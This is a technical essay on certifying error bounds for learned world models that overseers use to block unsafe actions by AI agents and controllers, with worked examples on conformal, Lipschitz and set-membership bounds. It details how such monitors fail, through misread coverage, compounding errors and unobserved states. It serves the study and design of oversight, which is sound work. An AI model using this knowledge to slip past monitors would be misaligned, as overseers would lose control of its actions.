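# Certifying error bounds on learned world models used for oversight

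## Learned world models and how overseers use them

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment, or a probability distribution over next states, from the current state and an action. The environment can be a warehouse floor, a power grid or a computer desktop. World models are traditionally used for planning. A robot, for example, can compare the predicted results of several movements before it makes one. They are also used for oversight. An overseer is any person or program that checks the actions of another machine, called the monitored system, which may be an AI agent or an ordinary industrial controller. The overseer runs a proposed action through the world model and blocks it if the predicted outcome is bad. Learned models make errors, so the overseer also needs to know how large the error can be. Certifying an error bound means deriving a limit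 on the error from data and stated assumptions, in a form that other people can check and dispute.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contrasts world models with language models. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, while a world model predicts, for example, how a room changes if someone opens the door. According to the brief, a central goal of world models is to predict the consequences of actions that were absent from the training data. An overseer has the least reason to trust predictions about those actions.

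*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's risks and defences, distinguishes evaluation from planning and from training on imagined experience. Overseers use world models for evaluation, in which the model predicts events or ranks behaviour but issues no actions itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider an evaluation useful as evidence only if the evaluator is independent enough of the system it evaluates and the simulated conditions cover the conditions of use.

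### From a prediction to a decision

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an overseer of this kind for AI agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. In their motivating example, an agent setting up a Python project finds that the code won't run and proposes changing the Python version in the base environment. Package managers and critical services depend on the old version, and repairing the damage can mean reinstalling the system. A guard that considers only the present step would miss this and approve the change as a harmless upgrade.

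SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model's input includes the screen state, the candidate action, the task and a list of written safety policies. It predicts, in ordinary language, the immediate change, the longer-term consequence and the policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score, and an action may go ahead only if its score is at or below a preset threshold. If no candidate passes, the agent receives the predicted risks as feedback and tries again.

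Chen and colleagues report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks, but the threshold rule makes no explicit allowance for prediction errors, which do occur. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested gates of this general design on four language-model agents. On digital workflows, the gate raised all four agents' safety scores. GLM-5.3-Flash's score rose from 64.4 to 74.5 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

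They also scored the predictions separately, against recorded runs. Several of the seven prediction models caught far fewer risky steps when they had to predict beyond the current action, even where overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most steps are harmless, so a model can have high average accuracy and still miss the dangerous steps that an overseer cares about.

Control engineers' standard way to allow for the error is to surround the prediction with a margin. *Model error* is the true next state, without noise, minus the prediction. *Noise* is the part of the next state, or of its measurement, that the state and action do not determine. The *residual* is the observed next state minus the prediction, which equals model error plus noise. Of these three quantities, only the residual can be computed directly from data. An *error set* is a set that its supplier claims contains the model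 error or the residual at a given state and action.

Write f(x, a) for the predicted next state when the monitored system takes action a in state x, E(x, a) for an error set for the residual, and S for the set of acceptable states. The check is then:

> Allow a if f(x, a) + r lies in S for every r in E(x, a). Otherwise block it.

If E covers only the model error, the overseer has to add the range of the noise too.

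*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives an example that shows how the error set affects an overseer's verdict. A delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the training data contain none of that traffic. In an illustration with invented figures, the rule requires at least 1 metre between the robot and any vehicle, and the model predicts a closest approach of 1.4 metres. With an error set of plus or minus 0.3 metres, the distance could be as little as 1.1 metres, and the action passes. With plus or minus 0.6 metres, it could be as little as 0.8 metres, and the overseer must block the action. The verdict here depends entirely on the width of the error set, and nobody has the data to say which width is right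 for the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified.

Constraint tightening in control engineering follows the same reasoning, but it builds in the margin by shrinking the acceptable set instead of enlarging the prediction. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) starts from a bound on the model error. A predicted state can satisfy a constraint while the true state violates it, so the filter holds the prediction to a stricter constraint than the real one. The stricter constraint must also leave a safe backup plan available at every step.

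The more recent *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a radius around the predicted next state, within which the true next state should fall with a chosen probability. A given change in state can change the safety margin by only a limited amount, so the radius determines the most margin that a prediction error within it could remove. An action counts as safe if its predicted margin is larger than that loss.

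A useful error bound has to be true and also narrow enough to let ordinary work through. The set of all possible errors is always valid, but an overseer who used it would block everything. Zhao and colleagues saw something close to this when they inverted the content of the predictions fed to one gate, which gave a safety score of 90.1 and a task completion score of 13.7.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

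Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious plan for this kind of oversight in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers may fail to find the serious failures. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. In the small check above, f and E together are the world model, S is the specification, and the test that every outcome lies in S is the verifier.

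They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design.
- **Level 1:** a trained black-box simulator.
- **Level 2:** a learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific models that humans have made.
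- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- **Level 4:** models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
- **Level 5:** no world model again, because the specification covers every possible world.

A neural network that predicts next states but whose inner workings nobody can read (a black box) is at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues justify this low rank well by noting that many learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". They also concede that engineers may be unable to write an accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand. Some learning seems unavoidable in those domains, and a black box is the easiest learned model to get.

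The formal definition in their appendix allows a world model to return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, instead of a single one. This accommodates what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which can't be assigned a probability. A black-box network with a valid error set therefore fits the definition. The network is no easier to audit than before, but a verifier can use the error set.

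The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), points out that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete symbolic rule sets. Even with complete rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data on initial conditions to derive strong guarantees. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that the gap between simulation and reality can never fully close.

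Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would be evidence that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

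The second reply is the weakest, since a model inside a powerful AI system is no help to an overseer who cannot extract or check it. The first seems right, but someone must then show that the stated uncertainty is large enough. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that present-day world models often lack uncertainty bounds, so the bound usually has to come from a separate argument.

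*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model need only be a sound overapproximation, meaning that its predictions must be true but can be imprecise. For example, a
 prediction that the temperature is below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact. She thinks the approach fits domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the drafting workshop, called it "risible" to claim that such overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous. He added that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful, because a guarantee holds only under its assumptions, and those can fail. The objection about vacuity is harder to dismiss, and it can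 only be answered case by case, by producing a bound that is both valid and narrow.

No one has done so for the most capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods could not give strong quantitative assurances about frontier AI, but that the research was worth continuing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme based on the idea, changed its plans later that year. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that it made little sense to pay for a specialised team to develop the AI side.

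Under its revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme moves £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The thesis also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which allow or block actions, has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where modelling is easier because people can write down the rules of a program far more completely than those of a warehouse. This does not make it easier to bound the error of a model learned from data.

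### A small example to compare methods

One artificial system is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Its state is a single number x, and the monitored system proposes only one action, to carry on, so the action drops out of the notation. The world model predicts a next state of 0.8x. The true next state is

> 0.8x + e(x) + w

where w is noise, spread uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and e(x) is the model error. The error is zero for x from 0 to 1. From 1 to 4 it grows as e(x) = 0.5(x − 1). All the data come from states between 0 and 1. The overseer has the model and the data but does not know e, and must keep the state at or below 3.2.

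| Current state x | Predicted next state | Model error e(x) | True next state, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Now suppose the system is at x = 3 and the proposed action is to continue. The model predicts that the state will shrink to 2.4, well under the limit. The state will actually grow to between 3.3 and 3.5, which is over the limit whatever the noise, so the right decision is to block the action.

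Every residual in the data lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so an overseer who used that range as the error set would expect a next state between 2.3 and 2.5 and allow the action. To make the right decision, the overseer needs an error set at x = 3 that extends above 0.8. The set is valid for every value of the noise only if it contains the whole interval from 0.9 to 1.1.

More data from between 0 and 1 would not help. If e were zero everywhere, the observations in that range would be exactly the same, but continuing from x = 3 would be safe. Any bound at x = 3 therefore has to come from an assumption that connects that state with the states in the data, and the three main approaches make different assumptions.

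Set-membership identification assumes limits on the noise and on how fast the error function can change. It keeps every error function that fits all the observations within those limits, and uses the range of their values at x = 3 as the error set. Gaussian-process and kernel methods assume that the error function is smooth in a precise, measurable sense. They derive a band around an estimate of the function, and the band typically widens away from the data. Conformal prediction assumes that the new case comes from the same source as a set of held-out cases. It measures residuals on the held-out cases and uses a high quantile of their sizes as the width.

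## What a bound on model error states

Calling an error bound "certified" does not specify how strong the claim about the error is. In the small example, two suppliers may both give the overseer an error set of plus or minus 0.1 labeled "95%". At x = 3, where the residual is about 1, both sets are useless, but one supplier's claim may be false and the other's true, because they can mean different things by "95%".

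### The kinds of guarantee

A worst-case bound states that the error lies in a set E if the noise never exceeds a given limit and the error function never changes faster than a given rate. It involves no probability, so it fails only if one of these assumptions is false. A probabilistic bound can also fail by chance, in a stated share of cases, even when all its assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a third kind, an estimate of the failure probability that converges on a valid upper bound as computation grows. This is much weaker, because the estimate may still be too low after any finite amount of computation.

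A probability means little unless we know what is random. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and who is right 95% of the time. The coverage is marginal if the 95% is an average over everyone who might come to the clinic. The doctor could then be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the forecasts for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. Conditional coverage requires a 95% probability of being right for each patient, whatever their age and history.

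Coverage can also be stated conditional on the calibration data, the held-out cases on which a supplier measures the model's errors. An overseer typically calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, but the marginal figure is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. The coverage of a conformal threshold varies randomly with the calibration set and follows a beta distribution centred around the target, as Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in forty gives a true coverage below 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

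All of these can be claims about one input at a time. A uniform bound holds at every input in a region at once, and overseers often need one because the actions they check aren't chosen at random. Suppose a planner compares 100 candidate actions, and each prediction has an independent 5% chance of falling outside its error set. The chance that all 100 predictions fall within their error sets is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A planner that then takes the best-looking candidate may well pick one whose prediction was too optimistic. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety check for robots that plan from camera images, acknowledges that its guarantee covers a plan drawn in the same way as the calibration plans, but not all the candidates simultaneously. Applying the guarantee to the plan the planner selects therefore requires a further assumption.

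| Claim | What is random | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | calibration data, current state, noise | The bound can fail every time at x = 3, if the system is rarely there |
| Conditional on the calibration data | current state, noise | The same |
| Conditional on the case | calibration data, noise | Almost every dataset can leave a failure at some state or other |
| Uniform over a region | the data | For 5% of datasets, the bound fails somewhere in the region |

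A bound can also concern either the model error or the residual, and in the small example an overseer who mistakes one for the other can end up with a bound that is 0.1 too small. Methods that compare predictions with observed next states give a bound on the residual. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) assume the true system is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the starting state and the residual equals the model error. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) allow random dynamics and use one error set to cover both the noise and the model error.

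### A 95% bound that fails where it matters

Suppose the small system spends 95% of its time between 0 and 1 and the other 5% at x = 3, and that the calibration data, unlike before, come from the same mixture. An error set of plus or minus 0.1 then always contains the residual between 0 and 1 and never contains it at x = 3, so its marginal coverage is exactly 95%, as claimed. At x = 3 the overseer makes the same mistake as before and always lets the system exceed the limit. Between 0 and 1 the check is always right but makes no difference, because the system can't get near the limit in one step from there.

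The obvious fix is to require a lower overall failure rate. Barber and colleagues show that an overall (marginal) failure rate of α × δ ensures a failure rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the cases. If a group of that size failed more often than α, its failures alone would push the overall rate above α × δ. Here the group is 5% of the cases and the target failure rate within it is 5%, so the overall rate must not exceed 0.25%. To meet that limit, an error set of constant width must grow from plus or minus 0.1 to plus or minus 1.09. With this wider set, the overseer correctly blocks the action at x = 3. But the set is also more than ten times too wide between 0 and 1, where the model is perfect. The extra width is harmless here, but on a crowded warehouse floor it would bring the robot to a halt.

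The main theorem of Barber and colleagues shows that any method that protects every group of a given size, whatever the distribution, gives bounds that are on average hardly narrower than those from the crude repair. Protecting fewer groups allows narrower bounds, and they construct a version for groups fixed in advance, such as all cases within some distance of a given point. An overseer who knows which states are dangerous can ask for coverage there, but somebody has to collect calibration data in those states.

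None of these guarantees limits the width of the error set, so a supplier could still return the whole number line. Insisting on exactly 95% doesn't help, because the supplier can toss a biased coin and return the whole line 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Coverage is then 95% in every single case, conditional on anything one likes, and the overseer has learned nothing. (Barber and colleagues use a coin of this sort in one of their lemmas.)

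How narrow the set has to be depends on the decision. At x = 3 the prediction is 0.8 below the limit, so the overseer has to stop the system whether the set is plus or minus 1.1 or plus or minus 50. At x = 0.5 the prediction is 2.8 below the limit, so the overseer can let the system run if the set is plus or minus 1.1 but has to stop it if the set is plus or minus 50. A coverage figure without a width is therefore of little use to an overseer, and so is an average width that leaves out the states where the margin is small.

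### Why data alone bound nothing

The small example is no special case: without some further assumption, no finite dataset bounds the error at a state that nobody observed. The proof is short. Let the observed states be x1 to xn, let z be any other state, and let d be the distance from z to the nearest observed state. Choose any height M and define a bump:

> b(x) = M × (1 − |x − z|/d) if |x − z| < d, and b(x) = 0 otherwise.

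The bump b is zero at every observed state and M at z. If the model error is e in one world and e + b in another, both worlds produce the same data under the same noise, so any procedure returns the same error set at z in both. To be valid in both worlds, the set has to contain e(z) and e(z) + M. Since M can be any number, a set that is valid in all such worlds has no finite limits.

Even a procedure allowed to fail 5% of the time must produce sets of infinite expected length, because it must include each value e(z) + M with probability at least 95%, and adding up those probabilities over all M gives infinity. If the observed states are random, the same argument works with a bump so narrow that hardly any dataset has a point under it. More generally, a method with conditional coverage for every distribution must produce sets of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs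 that recur with positive probability. Barber and colleagues trace this result to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

A numerical limit on the error function's slope can rule out the bump, whose sides have a slope of M/d. If the error function can change by at most K per unit of x, then the error at z differs from the error at the nearest observed state by at most K × d, so the bump is impossible when K is less than M/d. Smoothness alone does not rule it out, because a bump with rounded corners can also be smooth.

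Hongbo Wang's *Certified World Models* (2026) shows that someone who assumes only a maximum slope K can certify an error of at most ε only within a distance ε/K of the data. The limit is the same for networks of any size because it depends on what the data leave undetermined, not on how well the model fits them.

In the small example, the true slope is 0.5. With K = 0.5, an overseer who tolerates a model error of 0.25 gets certified states up to x = 1.5, and the best available bound at x = 3 is plus or minus 1.0. The true error there is exactly 1.0, so the bound holds with no margin. If the engineers had set K to 0.3, they would have certified a bound of plus or minus 0.6 at x = 3. After adding 0.1 for noise, the overseer would have expected at most 3.1 and allowed the action.

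Hongbo Wang prefers to assume symmetry rather than a slope limit. If a robot's surroundings obey the same physics in every direction, and the model has that symmetry built in, then rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees doesn't change the size of the error. Data from one direction then cover all of them, though the error isn't necessarily small. The symmetry of the world is also an assumption about places where nobody has looked, and it would be false if Delgrange's forklifts used only the north-south aisles.

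### From one step to many

So far the overseer has looked one step ahead, but many harms take longer to appear. In SafePred's motivating example, upgrading Python broke other services only later. To predict that far ahead, the overseer has to feed the model its own predictions, and the errors then build up.

Write g(x) for the true next state without noise. Suppose the one-step error |g(x) − f(x)| is at most r at every state that matters. Suppose also that the model has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most L × d apart. Let D_t be the distance between the true state x_t and the predicted state p_t after t steps. Adding and subtracting f(x_t) gives:

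> D_(t+1) = |g(x_t) − f(p_t)|
>
> ≤ |g(x_t) − f(x_t)| + |f(x_t) − f(p_t)|
>
> ≤ r + L × D_t

Each step thus adds a fresh error of at most r and multiplies the old one by at most L. Both paths start at the same place, so D_0 = 0, and after T steps:

> D_T ≤ r(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(T−1))

With r = 0.1 this comes to:

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
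| 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 4,550 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds r/(1 − L). When L equals 1, errors add up without fading. When L is above 1, they grow exponentially, so a bound that is useful at five steps can be too loose to use at fifty.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same formula for random transitions, using distances between probability distributions instead of between states. They also show that the formula can use the smaller of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants, and that no tighter formula of this kind exists for deterministic linear models. Noise enters in the same way as model error. A safety proof in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) includes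 a noise bound and an allowance for the unknown dynamics in the same sum.

The formula can mislead an overseer who measures the one-step error along the predicted path. If the small system starts at x = 2 with no noise, the model predicts that the state will shrink to 0.52 in six steps, but it actually climbs to 3.28, over the limit. The model's Lipschitz constant is 0.8, so the sum for six steps is 3.69. The one-step error along the predicted path is largest at the start, where it is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1.84 on the prediction error, so the overseer expects a state of at most 2.37 and lets the system run.

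The bound is wrong because the derivation used the error at the true states. Along the true path, the one-step error rises to 0.95, which gives a bound of 3.51, high enough that the overseer would have blocked the run. Reordering the derivation would let it use the error at the predicted states, but then L has to be the Lipschitz constant of the real system, which is 1.3 here and which the overseer doesn't know. Asadi and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the one-step bound to hold at every state and action. An overseer needs at least a uniform bound over a region that is certain to contain the true path.

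The growth also appears in measurements. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several world models in simple environments and found that one, MoSim, had relatively low error in the short term and exponentially growing error in the long term. The errors of the other three differed less as the horizon grew. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), two models of a walking robot both predicted its joint angles to within 0.03 radians over 32 steps, the horizon used in training, so a test of that length would hardly have distinguished them. Beyond that, one model diverged, and its predicted robot had collapsed by step 96. The other remained stable for all 160 steps, with an error of about 0.08 radians.

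### Chances of failure over many steps

The probability of error also accumulates over steps, and how it does so depends on the kind of guarantee that holds at each step. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a very simple example of how a verifier could account for the model's unreliability. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets its specification relative to the model for n steps, then one should believe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n that the policy meets it in the real world.

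Multiplying is legitimate if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that all the earlier steps went well. The success probability is then a product of n factors, each at least 1 − ε. A marginal bound gives no such thing. It limits how often step 7 goes wrong across all runs, without regard to what happened in steps 1 to 6. From marginal bounds alone one can only add up the chances of failure, which is called the union bound:

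> probability that every step goes well ≥ 1 − n × ε

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the product is 0.37 and the union bound is 0. The true success rate can actually be 0. If a robot meets a forklift exactly once in each 100-step delivery round, at a random step, and the model is wrong only then, each step has a 1% chance of error but every round contains an error. The same per-step error rate also fits a model that is perfect on 99% of rounds and wrong throughout the remaining 1%. The per-step figure is therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 99%.

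When n × ε is small, the two formulas nearly agree. An overseer who wants a 99% probability over 100 steps needs an ε of about 0.0001 under either formula. The main difficulty is establishing an ε that small. The conditional version is also harder to establish than it may look, because the condition includes all the choices the monitored system has made so far.

A supplier can limit the total failure probability by setting a failure budget for the whole run and dividing it among the steps. With a budget of 10% and 100 steps, each step gets 0.1%. Cleaveland and colleagues say that earlier conformal methods did this, and they consider the resulting regions too wide for planning. Dividing the budget also requires more data. A finite conformal threshold at the 0.1% level requires at least 999 held-out trajectories, while a single threshold at the 10% level requires only nine.

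Their alternative is to calibrate one number per trajectory, its largest prediction error over all steps. A bound on the largest error bounds all the others, so the entire allowed failure probability can go to one threshold. Errors usually grow over time, so without an adjustment the late steps would largely determine the threshold, and the first step would get a region as wide as the last. They therefore multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the maximum, and use a separate set of trajectories to choose weights that make the threshold small. Kim and colleagues similarly divide each error by its typical size at that step and in that coordinate.

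Trajectory-level calibration does not always do better than an even split of the budget. Ma and colleagues compared the two in simulated control tasks, using 1,000 calibration trajectories. Both verified about the same level of safety in most tasks, and the even split did better on a simulated two-dimensional drone. The researchers explain that their training had produced error bounds of similar size at every step, so the optimised weights were nearly uniform.

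A bound on the worst error along the path the system takes is enough for safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make this point about robust controllers, whose designers usually assume a bound over all states and inputs. A path-level bound is much easier to obtain from data, but it covers only paths generated in the same way as the calibration paths, which excludes those generated by a new policy. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of tasks, which someone has to choose. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the probability is taken over planning problems with varying surroundings and goals, so the guarantee applies to a problem drawn from that distribution and not to one particular awkward doorway that a robot faces every day.

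The kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse. Ma and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability 1 − α for every fixed initial state, but their calibration on randomly drawn initial states guarantees this only on average over those states. The resulting error is small. If the predicted sets avoid the unsafe region for a share p of initial states, the theorem gives a safety probability of p(1 − α), while marginal coverage justifies only p − α. With p = 0.95 and α = 0.1, these are 0.855 and 0.85.

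### Reachable tubes and feedback

A single distance D_T is the same for all directions and all states. A reachable tube is more precise: for each step, it gives a set containing every state the system could be in. To build it, one starts with the current state and, at each step, applies the model to every point in the set and enlarges the result by the error set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a check of this type. The overseer simulates a candidate action followed by a learned safety policy, surrounds the simulated path with a tube that represents the residual error, and certifies the action only if the tube contains no unsafe states.

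Assume that in the small example the residual stays within plus or minus 0.1 everywhere between 0 and 1. From x = 1 the tube runs as follows:

| Step | Lowest possible state | Highest possible state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.66 |

The fifth set reaches just below 0, where the assumed error bound no longer applies, so nobody can compute a sixth. The tube is still far from the limit of 3.2 then. The tube's size depends on the error bound, and the error bound has to hold everywhere in the tube, so it is hard to determine one without the other.

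In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) use an error bound that varies from place to place. They calibrate it around a planned path, but the real system may be anywhere in the tube around that path. They therefore assign each step its own failure probability, a penalty for differences between calibration data and use, and a further penalty that depends on the tube. The sum over all steps is an upper limit on the chance that any of the bounds fails. They also distinguish the failure probability of one plan from the larger probability for a run in which the system replans many times.

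Planning a feedback controller along with the path keeps the tube narrow. The growth formula applies when nothing corrects the system along the way. Suppose L = 1.2 and r = 0.1, and a controller that measures the state at each step pulls it back towards the plan strongly enough to reduce the factor of 1.2 to 0.7. The deviation then never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33, compared with a bound of 18.7 after 20 steps without feedback. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, build controllers that bound the deviation in this way, and use conformal prediction to limit the chance that the required conditions fail. The system therefore stays inside the tube with a stated probability.

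An overseer does not usually steer the monitored system, so it can count on feedback only when a backup controller takes over, if there is one. With a backup controller, a check needs to look ahead only as far as the next action plus the time the controller takes to reach a safe state. Afterwards the overseer measures the state again and starts from zero error. For a robot that can brake, a few steps may be enough. A software agent that has deleted a database has no equivalent of braking, so the overseer needs either a long horizon or a rule against the deletion itself.

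### How far ahead a learned model can be trusted

Setting the largest tolerable error and solving the growth formula for the number of steps gives the horizon, which is how many steps the model can be trusted for. Hongbo Wang derives it for errors that expand, stay level or contract, in a theorem about models with imperfect built-in symmetry, but the same arithmetic applies to one-step errors in general. If errors contract, the accumulated error levels off, and the horizon is unlimited if that level is below the tolerance. If they stay level, a model ten times as accurate can be trusted for ten times as many steps. If they expand, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. At L = 1.2, making the model ten times as accurate adds about 13 steps, whatever its initial accuracy.

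Wang tests such horizons on learned models in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026). The procedure computes an error curve from the median one-step error and an estimated growth rate, then finds the last step at which the curve is within the tolerance. A median is not an upper bound and the growth rate is only an estimate, so the horizon could be too long. Wang therefore compares the computed horizons with measured ones on held-out audits and scales the curve up until the computed horizon is no longer than the measured one in the required share of cases.

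The scaling turned out to be unnecessary. In 50 audits the computed horizon never exceeded the measured one, which puts the failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The typical certified horizon was about two thirds of the measured one, so the certificate was cautious but still informative. But the horizons were only one to eight steps long, on simulated manipulation tasks in which errors hardly expand, and the 50 audits were the ones that passed stability filters out of an original 75. Wang calls the certificate a distributional audit, not a worst-case guarantee.

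Using conformal tubes, Ma and colleagues certified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, while none of the competing methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20. They trained the policy and the model together to make the result easy to verify, which an overseer of somebody else's system can't do. With their 2,000 test states and chosen error rates, their formula gives a confidence level of at most 83%, even if every test state passes.

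These horizons are shorter than overseers would like. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), engineers using the classical simplified models of complex machinery could certify predictions for tens of seconds, an order of magnitude too short for working through contingencies. Learned world models give stable predictions over much longer periods in harder domains, but this stability has only been observed empirically, and no one has certified it.

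An overseer with a short horizon can measure the state more often if measurements are easy to obtain. When they are scarce, an overcautious bound can itself cause harm. In *Certified World Models*, Hongbo Wang simulated a chaotic system of 40 variables and gave an agent a fixed number of observations to keep its forecasts accurate. One version timed its observations by the horizon of a model with the right symmetry built in. The other used the horizon of a model that overestimated the growth of errors about threefold, so it observed too often and ran out of observations early. Both versions used the same forecaster, but the error exceeded the tolerance 63% of the time in the overcautious version and 10% of the time in the other.

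## Set membership: keeping every model the data have not ruled out

Set-membership identification assumes a limit on the noise and discards every model that can't explain some observation without exceeding that limit. The remaining models form the feasible set, and the spread of their predictions at a given state and action serves as the error bound.

The idea comes from control engineering. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, Bertsekas (1971) described unknown quantities by sets that contain them instead of by probabilities. In *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) applied this to tracking a system's state. They assumed only that the disturbances and measurement errors lie in given bounded sets, and looked for all the states compatible with the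 observations. Fogel and Huang (1982) extended the approach to system identification, where the unknown is the rule that governs the system.

Let z_t be the state and action at step t, collected into one input, and let y_t be the next state. Suppose that y_t = θ\* z_t + w_t, where θ\* is a fixed but unknown table of parameters and no coordinate of the noise w_t ever exceeds W in size. Then:

> feasible set = all θ for which no coordinate of y_t − θ z_t exceeds W in size, at any observation t

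### A case with one unknown number

Suppose y = θz + w, where the noise w is at most 0.1 in absolute value. The first observation is z = 1, y = 0.85, so θ must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. The second is z = 2, y = 1.55, so 2θ must lie between 1.45 and 1.65, which puts θ between 0.725 and 0.825. Only values of θ from 0.75 to 0.825 are consistent with both observations.

If the overseer's world model uses θ = 0.8, its model error at input z is (θ\* − 0.8)z. At z = 3, this error lies between −0.15 and 0.075. With noise included, the residual lies between −0.25 and 0.175.

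An overseer who can choose the world model would do better with the midpoint, 0.7875, which is at most 0.0375 from the truth. A model at either end of the interval could be wrong by twice as much. Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993) cite the general version of this result in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*. For a class of linear systems, the best achievable worst-case error is within a factor of two of the diameter of the uncertainty set.

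### Why the true model stays in the set

At every observation, y_t − θ\* z_t = w_t, and w_t is within the limit by assumption, so θ\* passes every test.

This argument holds however the inputs are chosen. They can come from a random experiment, a planner that picks the best-looking action, or an adversary (which the section on adapting systems covers). The noise doesn't have to be random either. Because the true model is in the set after every observation, the bound holds at all times and for all inputs at once, with no failure probability to divide among the steps.

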